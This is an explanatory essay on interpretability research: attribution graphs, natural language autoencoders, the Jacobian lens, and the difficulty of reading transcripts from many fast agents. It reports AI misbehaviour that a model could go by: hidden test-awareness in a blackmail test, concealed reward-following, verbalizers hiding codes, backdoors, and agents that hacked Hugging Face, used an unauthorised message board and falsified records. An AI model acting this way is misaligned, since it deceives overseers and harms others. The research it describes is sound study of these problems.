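3. They calculate each arrow by multiplying the activation of the earlier feature by the strength of its connection to the later one. If a feature has activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.5, it contributes 1 to the later feature's input.
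4. A program removes the features and arrows that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour.
5. People label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
6. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

A graph can contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows even after the fourth step. The error terms have no interpretation, and because attention is fixed, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why. The substitute is also a rough copy. On a small test model, the largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, though Ameisen's group had left out the easiest tokens.

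### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model with 30 million features. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of the computation split into two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. It starts with features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60, which lead to a feature for totals near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to one for totals ending in 5. The two results are then combined to give 95. The estimate can be quite rough, because 95 is the only number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5.

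The feature for a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. Before the cut-off that decides whether a feature is active, its input f is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from two numbers, and the feature is active whenever that input is positive. To recognise a total of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the inputs for both pairs must be positive. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose inputs have the same combined value because they use the same four contributions. At least one of these inputs must therefore be positive too, so the feature will also respond to a pair that doesn't make 5. Because no single step can recognise a total in general,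 the model first recognises particular combinations and then groups those with the same result.

Experiments on the real model mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen's group suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the same tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The group warns against reading too much into such details.

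Lindsey and colleagues found that the entry for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that wasn't written as arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to predict the publication year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

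### Carrying the one

Lindsey's group also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That answer described the method schools teach, but the graph for that prompt contained the same two paths as before.

If the model had carried the 1, the size of its answer would have depended on the sum of the last digits. But suppressing the last-digit path left the size estimate mostly intact. The answer 98 is weaker evidence against carrying, because 9 and 9 also add up to more than ten and would produce a carry too. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so it cannot completely rule out something like carrying elsewhere.

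According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It developed its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Its reply soundly justifies 95 as the correct answer but poorly describes how the model got there. People show a similar gap when they give tidy accounts of things they did by habit. Researchers therefore cannot find out how a model works just by asking it. However, this exchange involved one sum and a small model from 2024, and the reasoning a model writes before answering can affect its answer.

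### The price of a graph

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced person could spot the key steps in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, although checking it could take longer. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take one person 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or up to a year of full-time work, and perhaps 250 would give satisfying insight.

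These figures exclude training the substitute, which is expensive but is done only once per model. They also cover simple prompts. Lindsey's group reports that its most consistent finding was "massive complexity" even in simple contexts, and that describing the mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. This is an example, in a real model, of Yampolskiy's dilemma between accurate and short explanations.

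### Will such explanations scale?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people could and should learn to read AI models before the models became too powerful. He described the aim as something like a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings (quoted in Reece, 2025). ZME Science's *We Don't Know How AI Works* reports that Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Reliably understanding models' internals may take longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's estimate of five to ten years.

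Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of the Center for AI Safety replied in May 2025 with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of work on mechanisms had produced little of practical use. Their doubt about a short explanation is reasonable, since a terabyte of text would fill more than 300 million pages. They would rather start with patterns across a whole network that correspond to traits such as honesty, and leave the individual parts unexplained.

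A few lines of trigonometry explain almost everything that the modular addition network's 227,000 weights do, so a network with many weights can sometimes have a short explanation. But modular addition itself has a short description. A language model also stores names, dates, idioms and the plots of novels, which no formula will generate. An explanation of how the model looks up facts need not include the facts themselves. No one knows whether the model's judgement and choice of goals have a short explanation, as the arithmetic does, or a long one, like a list of facts.

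Evidence from larger models was already mixed. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picked the right letter in multiple-choice questions. They identified the parts of the model responsible and described compactly how these worked with the usual letters A to D. The description only partly explained the model's behaviour when they replaced the letters with random labels.

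Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported another disappointment in March 2025. To detect harmful intent in users' requests, the team compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with simple linear probes, the method McGrath's group had used on AlphaZero. The probes did better, especially on kinds of requests that had not appeared in training, and needed much less computation. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as the team's main aim. Progress had disappointed the team, which had also found it hard to tell whether a new explanation was any good. It now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem, use the simplest method that might work, and measure whether it helps.

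Neel Nanda leads that team, and he did most of the work of decoding the modular addition network. In a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he criticises the hope, which he once held, that looking inside models could provide highly reliable safeguards. Researchers who find no sign of deception in a network cannot tell whether there was none or their tools missed it. He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several.

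The two sides disagree more about what to aim for than about the current state of the research. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss computation that matters for safety, and they treat it as a step towards better ones. The pragmatists still look inside models. A probe can detect harmful intent without anyone knowing how the model recognises it, which is useful for a filter. But someone has to decide what a probe should look for, so probes are less useful against a danger nobody has thought of. Attribution graphs can reveal unexpected steps, such as the two paths to 95, which is the best argument for continuing with them.

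### Letting machines do the reading

Programs can do some of the work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that removes a model's internal connections one at a time and keeps only those that matter for a chosen task. For a task that involves comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in a small version of GPT-2, all of which researchers had already found by hand. People still had to work out what the connections did. Attribution graphs automate more of the search, but Ameisen's group found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method grouped the features well enough.

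By 2026 the amount of material to interpret had become a problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, reports that even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. If a reply is 500 tokens long and 100 features are active on each token, someone would have 50,000 activations to consider, many of them about punctuation or grammar. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features were active on the average, there would be 100 activations to consider for the whole reply.

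In one example, a model had to name the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged which kind of feature better described a set of turns and preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time. But because averaging loses detail, when it had to use the features to pick out one turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

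If an AI model reads the features and people read its summary, they have to trust the summary. They can test parts of it by intervening, as researchers did with the addition graph when they suppressed a last digit. But no interpretability tool offers a guarantee like the one Lean gives for a proof, because an explanation of a network can pass every test tried so far and still leave out something important. Other researchers try to translate activations into words without tracing circuits.

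For modular addition, people have reached every grade of understanding that applies. They can predict the network's answers, change them by intervention and describe nearly all of the mechanism, although they still disagree about one step. A network that only adds has no reasons of its own to understand, but we can see why its method works. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums, people have a tested outline of the mechanism that leaves out how attention directs information. The language model combines an estimate and an addition table, both familiar, in an unfamiliar way. The obstacles so far have been practical ones, namely the number of parts, the hours of work and the occasional wrong choice of description. Neither case required a concept that people lacked, although arithmetic is probably one of the last places we would expect to need one.

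## Translating a model's internal states into words

An experienced researcher needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph, even for a simple prompt, but anyone can read a paragraph of English in under a minute. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods for turning a model's activations into words. If words can capture most of what a model computes, people could follow its reasoning without learning to read diagrams of features. But part of the computation might have no good description in any human language, and people could easily miss that part if they saw only words.

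### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses activations and then rebuilds them, but its compressed version is a passage of English. It works on one internal state at a time, meaning the activations at a single layer and token.

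Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the method uses three copies of the same language model:

- The target is the model that researchers want to understand. It reads text as usual, and its weights stay fixed.
- The verbalizer receives one of the target's internal states in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
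- The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original state.

Nobody knows beforehand what an internal state means, so nobody can mark the paragraphs right or wrong. But researchers do have the original numbers and can measure how close the reconstructor came. If h is the original state and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to make this reconstruction loss small:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

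To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente's group converts it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of the target's states over a large body of text. A reconstructor that always output h̄, regardless of the paragraphs, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If always outputting h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.8, and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, then its FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7.

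Training has two stages. An ordinary language model has never been given an internal state in its prompt and writes nonsense about it, so the researchers use the first stage to train on examples. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the target's state at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

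In the next stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, so no summaries are needed. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style helps keep the verbalizer's text readable. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. This score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

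### Why variance is not meaning

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of the spread in a state's numbers a description captures, regardless of how the model uses those numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that the text captures 70% of the state's meaning. Suppose an internal state consists of two independent numbers. The first is −10 or 10, equally often, and records something trivial about the page layout. The second is −1 or 1, equally often, and determines whether the model answers no or yes. Their variances are 100 and 1, so a description that conveys only the layout explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, while one that conveys only the answer explains about 1%.

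The results for real models also suggest that the score is a poor guide to content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had good reason to expect certain information in the states, and tested whether the descriptions contained it. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests, although the models differ too much for a clean comparison. The FVE alone doesn't show whether the 20% to 40% of variance that an NLA leaves unexplained is noise, details that would take too long to write out, or something important for which there are no words.

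### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Editing a description is one way to test whether it matters. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

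The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into internal states. The researchers subtracted the original version's state from the edited one's, scaled the difference, and added it to the model's real state at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, with endings such as one that described the man's hunger as "like a ferocious mouse". Some other endings were odd, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

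A more drastic edit, replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the mouse text, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same edit worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme. The plan in Opus 4.6 may depend on other layers or tokens, or the reconstruction may lose part of the plan.

Adding a representation of "mouse" to a model's state might make it write "mouse" directly, without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the state, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes had less effect. This is better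 evidence that the text described a belief that the model's choice depended on. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Translation was most useful for investigating an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the verbalizer repeatedly produced text about the user really being a Russian speaker. These references began before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

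The NLA's descriptions of a fixation on the user's "real" language suggested that someone might have translated foreign questions in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of the original language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were right about the theme, because the faulty data existed independently of the NLA.

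### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Developers test whether models would do anything dangerous by putting them in staged situations. One test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer. The model has access to a company's email, which shows that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in a real company, and developers can't detect this by reading its answer if the answer doesn't mention the suspicion.

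In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test. The verbalizer's text for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports similar signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned any there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website.

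To get such figures, Fraser-Taliente's group translated the model's internal state at 50 random tokens in each response. Another model checked the translations and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 referred to a test. Two of the researchers marked 186 translations by hand and agreed with this grader on 97%. Because one translation is enough to count a response, small errors add up. A grader that wrongly flagged one translation in a thousand would wrongly flag nearly 5% of responses. But the low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes alone don't explain the rates in tests.

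Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement followed:

- They pushed the model's internal states towards those that occur when a prompt announces a test, or away from them. The measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six sets of test questions.
- They had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven test sets to look more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone puzzled by a result in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

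These results support the direction of the measurement but not its size. If an NLA finds signs of suspicion in 20% of responses, that does not mean the model suspected a test 20% of the time. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it found suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even translations taken next to the model's stated suspicion often contained no sign of it.

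### Invented details and hidden codes

NLA descriptions also contain false claims, which researchers call confabulations. For the carrot couplet, the verbalizer produced a quotation about wearing a white jacket while painting that appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Errors like this, with the right theme but a wrong detail, were typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims against the original passages, and general claims about the topic were correct more often than names or quotations.

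Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, which can help readers recognise false claims without the original text. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

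All these checks concern statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A statement such as "the model suspects a trick" can't be checked that way, so the researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method. In one case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

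The text might also be a code. The loss rewards only good reconstruction, so the verbalizer could learn to use, say, the order of the paragraphs to convey something to the reconstructor that no reader would guess. To test for this, the researchers gave the reconstructor altered versions of the text. They shuffled it to destroy any message carried by the order, and paraphrased it or translated it into French to destroy any message carried by the exact words. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising each description in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

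These tests found little sign of a code in the finished NLAs. But in some early runs without the example summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising, so the reconstructor could evidently use text that people couldn't understand. Fraser-Taliente's group thinks enough further training would probably lead to such codes again.

### Words that a model is ready to say

The other method, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), needs no translator. It finds which words an internal state makes a model more likely to say, either at once or later in the text. The calculation uses a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry shows how much one number in the last layer would change if one number in the internal state rose slightly.

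The table is different for every text, because the effect of a number depends on the context. The researchers therefore averaged it over many tokens and a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the state at the chosen layer, and h_final is the state in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. If raising one of the numbers in h made "spider" more likely in one text and less likely by the same amount in another, the two effects would cancel, but an effect that made the word more likely in nearly every text would remain.

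To read a particular state, one multiplies it by J and then applies the steps that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into word probabilities:

readout = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The result is a ranked list of tokens, and people read the top few. Some examples from Claude models show what it can reveal:

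| What the model was doing | Tokens near the top of the list |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider |
| Copying a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 | arithmetic, then nine, then seven |
| Working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42, then 49 |
| Reading fabricated search results | fake, injection, fraud, poison |

The word "then" refers to later layers. The model wrote neither "spider" nor the intermediate numbers, so the lens was showing steps on the way to an answer. When Gurnee's group swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the one matching the new concept 70% of the time.

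Researchers also used the J-lens to test whether suspicion affects behaviour. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a version of the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists. The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the model's internal states. The model then openly called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. It still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test.

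### A small part of the activations

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, but only around 25 are clearly active at once. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can make up. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, and in roughly the first third of the layers it contains almost nothing people can interpret.

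The same paper shows how misleading that percentage can be. The researchers recorded how Sonnet 4.5 represented various concepts, and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the inside part with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they instead replaced the much larger outside part, adjusted to equal strength, this happened in only 5% of trials.

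To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers suppressed it. At every token, through a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, recognise ungrammatical sentences and find answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression, and it became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate steps were then in the text.

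Another experiment found the same division within a single passage. The model read some Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It evidently had another representation of the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

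The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in material that a model reads, appears as two separate words, and a reader has to guess that they belong together. Gurnee's group has begun to extend the method to phrases, but a list still does not show how its items are connected. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs, or from a question about whether eight spiders have legs. At some points the top tokens make no sense. The researchers don't know whether this is noise, a concept without a single-word name, or something real that they don't recognise.

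### A comparison with human minds

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, compare it with the new findings. According to the theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems outside awareness, while a little information at a time becomes available to all of them. People can talk about that information, keep it in mind and use it for new purposes. Nobody designed the J-space to work this way, but it seems to do much the same.

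Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the brain and a language model. The brain has loops that can keep a thought active without new input, while the model processes each token in one pass through its layers and has no body or lasting memory of its conversations. They initially doubted that content enters the model's J-space in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that marks conscious perception in people. In later experiments, Gurnee's group fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers represented both countries in proportion to the mixture, while the middle layers mostly represented one or the other.

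People understand one another even though they have access to very little of what their own brains do. Nobody can report how they keep their balance or recognise a face, and their friends do not need to know. On a hopeful reading, a model's plans, doubts and conclusions pass through a part of the model that we can put into words, and most of the rest is routine work like keeping balance. Whether any of this makes a model conscious is a separate question.

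Another reason for caution is that people, like the model that claimed to have carried the 1, often invent explanations of their own behaviour, as Dehaene and Naccache point out. In choice blindness experiments, people choose between two photographs of faces, receive the one they rejected through sleight of hand, and often explain why they preferred it.

The commentary is not wholly independent, because Anthropic invited it, it grew out of an exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft. Anthropic published it with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). One of the others is by Neel Nanda, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

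### What has no words

One objection to the hopeful reading is that a tool that outputs words can find only what has words. The J-lens starts from the vocabulary and looks for matching directions. An NLA has to describe every state, even one that has no good description. If a model used a xeno-representation, the J-lens might show a scatter of loosely related tokens, and the NLA might produce a vague or false paragraph. Both kinds of output do occur, but noise and ordinary errors could also produce them.

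Some of what lies outside the J-space can still be put into words. For example, to wrap text at the right width, a model tracks how many characters are already on the line. This count does not appear in the J-space while the model is just writing, but it does when someone asks for it, and the model can then answer "46". People already had a concept for the count, and researchers had studied it with other tools. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping of this kind, including grammar. NLAs are also less restricted than the J-lens because they use sentences, which can describe things that have no single name.

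The worry is more serious for behaviour a model carries out automatically. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as fluent Spanish did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. A model may be unable to put its own trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. People could understand such a trigger once they found it, but reading translations might never lead them to it.

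The internal states of language models may also be unusually easy to translate into words. Gurnee's group suggests that the J-space consists of words because language models take in and produce words. People also think in pictures and movements, and the researchers predict that a model able to generate images might develop a visual workspace. Words might capture much less of the internal states of a system that mainly controlled a robot or designed proteins.

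### Finding only what one looks for

People can also miss a concept that does have a name because they never thought to look for it. Linear probes and systems that answer questions about activations both have this weakness. A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers had asked whether the state represented a Russian speaker, the system could have guessed yes. Fraser-Taliente's group built such systems and found that rephrasing a question could shift their scores by 10%.

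NLAs are unsupervised, meaning that nobody labels the states with the right answers during the main training. Nobody told the verbalizer to look for the user's native language, and probably nobody would have thought to. The method therefore largely answers the objection for familiar concepts, because it can bring up a concept that people have but did not expect.

The method does much less to free the search from human concepts. The example summaries in the first stage come from a prompt that, as the researchers admit, "deliberately leads the witness". It asks Opus 4.5 for the four or five most important features and suggests kinds to consider, such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. The finished verbalizer still writes in that style. If training rewards it for conveying a concept with no ordinary name, it has to approximate the concept with familiar phrases or drift towards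 the gibberish that the researchers try to prevent. They did not study how much the prompt biases the results. One way to find out would be to train several NLAs starting from very different example summaries and compare their descriptions.

People still have to choose what to look for in the translations. The figures on test awareness come from a grader that looks for references to tests, because the researchers already cared about tests. They might not have noticed a different suspicion in the same descriptions. Reading everything is hardly possible, since an NLA produces around 500 tokens about each state. For a single layer, a conversation of 10,000 tokens would yield about five million tokens of description, as much as several dozen novels.

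### Who checks the translator?

Other models can read and sort that much text, but using them adds to the risk that all the models involved share the same blind spots. NLAs already carry this risk because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are copies of the model under study, a related model writes the first examples, and another judges whether the claims are true.

A good reconstruction shows only that the two copies use words in the same way, which may not be the ordinary way. Suppose two people both use "red" for green and "green" for red. If one names the colour of a traffic light and the other paints it from that description, the painting will match the light, but a third person who hears the description will think a red light is green. In an NLA, the example summaries make such a swap unlikely for common words because they tie the text to ordinary English at the start. They offer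 less protection for claims about a model's motives, because those summaries are themselves guesses by another model.

If a model is dishonest, the verbalizer, which is a copy of it, might be dishonest too. Fraser-Taliente's group thinks the training works against this because it rewards the verbalizer for conveying the state fully, and leaving out a secret would make the reconstruction worse. But the toy example with two numbers shows that the penalty could be tiny if the secret accounted for little of the state's variance. The verbalizer could also add conclusions that the state does not contain. The group considers this less likely than when the model is questioned directly, because the verbalizer sees only a single state and not the whole conversation.

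The best checks therefore use evidence from outside the loop. The faulty Russian data would have been in the training set whether or not an NLA existed. A successful edit changes the behaviour of the target, which had no part in the training. The J-lens calculates its lists from the target's weights, without a second model that could invent details, so agreement between the two methods would be some evidence of accuracy, although both express their results in words. A verbalizer made from an unrelated model would provide a more independent check, but it would first have to learn to read another model's states.

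So far, these tools have helped people predict and change some of what a model does, with mixed success. They have also revealed apparent reasons for its behavior, such as a suspected test or a reward for even numbers. They reveal much less about mechanism. The J-lens can put a few intermediate steps in order, while NLAs describe what a state contains but not how the model computed it. The computation the translations require, their false details and the single-token vocabulary are practical limits. There might also be a limit in principle within the unexplained variance, but nobody has shown that any of it is both important to the model and impossible to put into words.

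## Reading the reasoning of many fast agents

A translation of a model's internal states, or the text an AI system writes as it works, helps only if somebody has time to read it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI invited outside investigators to find out what happened and why. The agents had reasoned in something close to English, and most of their reasoning survived, so any difficulty in understanding them should come mainly from how fast they worked and how much they wrote.

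### Thirty-four years of reading

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. It also describes about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written chain of thought. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

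Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person about 1,167 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. A minute each may not be enough, because the messages were dense strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context, and some files were whole bundles of code.

The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. Suppose they averaged only one million. At about 1.3 tokens to a word, 1,300 transcripts would contain a billion words. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert, who combined 190 studies of reading speed in 2019, found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. One person would therefore need

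1,000,000,000 words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 4.2 million minutes,

or about 70,000 hours. That is 34 years of forty-hour weeks without a holiday.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated more generally that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit because readers can guess much of what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

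The estimate is controversial. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that it leaves out most of the work the brain does to control the body. A typist, for example, sits upright and moves ten fingers, and none of that appears in the text. The figure also depends on the activity, since reading 238 words a minute comes to about 20 bits a second by the same method. The dispute hardly matters for the July record, because the brain's capacity to control the body doesn't help anyone read a transcript.

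A commercial language model can easily write 100 tokens a second. That is about 4,600 words a minute, or 19 times as fast as a person reads. A developer can also run thousands of copies at once. Models read even faster than they write. OpenAI let the investigators process up to 40 million tokens a minute with one of its models on their first visit, and up to 400 million on their last.

| Reader | Tokens per minute | Time to read 1.3 billion tokens once |
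|---|---|---|
| One person | about 310 | 34 years of forty-hour weeks |
| A hundred people | about 31,000 | 17 to 18 weeks |
| AI model, first visit | 40 million | 33 minutes |
| AI model, last visit | 400 million | 3 minutes |

### Watching in slow motion

Speed alone does not stop people from studying a computation, because once it is recorded they can go through it as slowly as they like. Someone who has the model's weights can also feed a saved transcript back into the model, recompute its activations at any token, and examine them with a natural language autoencoder or another tool. Even Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which does what a person can do but faster, could be studied this way.

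Replay requires a complete and truthful record and a model that still runs. In this case, the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in small experiments that were easy to spot. The investigators also couldn't use the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. These problems would have been just as harmful if the agents had been slow.

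Speed matters more when somebody has to act while the agents are still running. The July messages arrived over about five days, or 125 hours. If each message took a minute to read, a large company could have kept up by having nine or ten people reading at any given time. Keeping up with the transcripts, even at a million tokens each, would have taken about 560 people at a time. They would also have had to know which agents to watch, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

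In a post on X, Greenblatt writes that the investigators gained a decent understanding of several key developments only on the final day of their last visit. That day was 16 August, more than a month after the attack ended. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Nobody reads all of a company's mail

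People claim, with some justification, to understand companies and markets without seeing everything that happens in them. A large company produces more email in a week than its directors could read in a lifetime, and nobody looks at every trade on a stock exchange. Perhaps people can understand a thousand agents in the same way.

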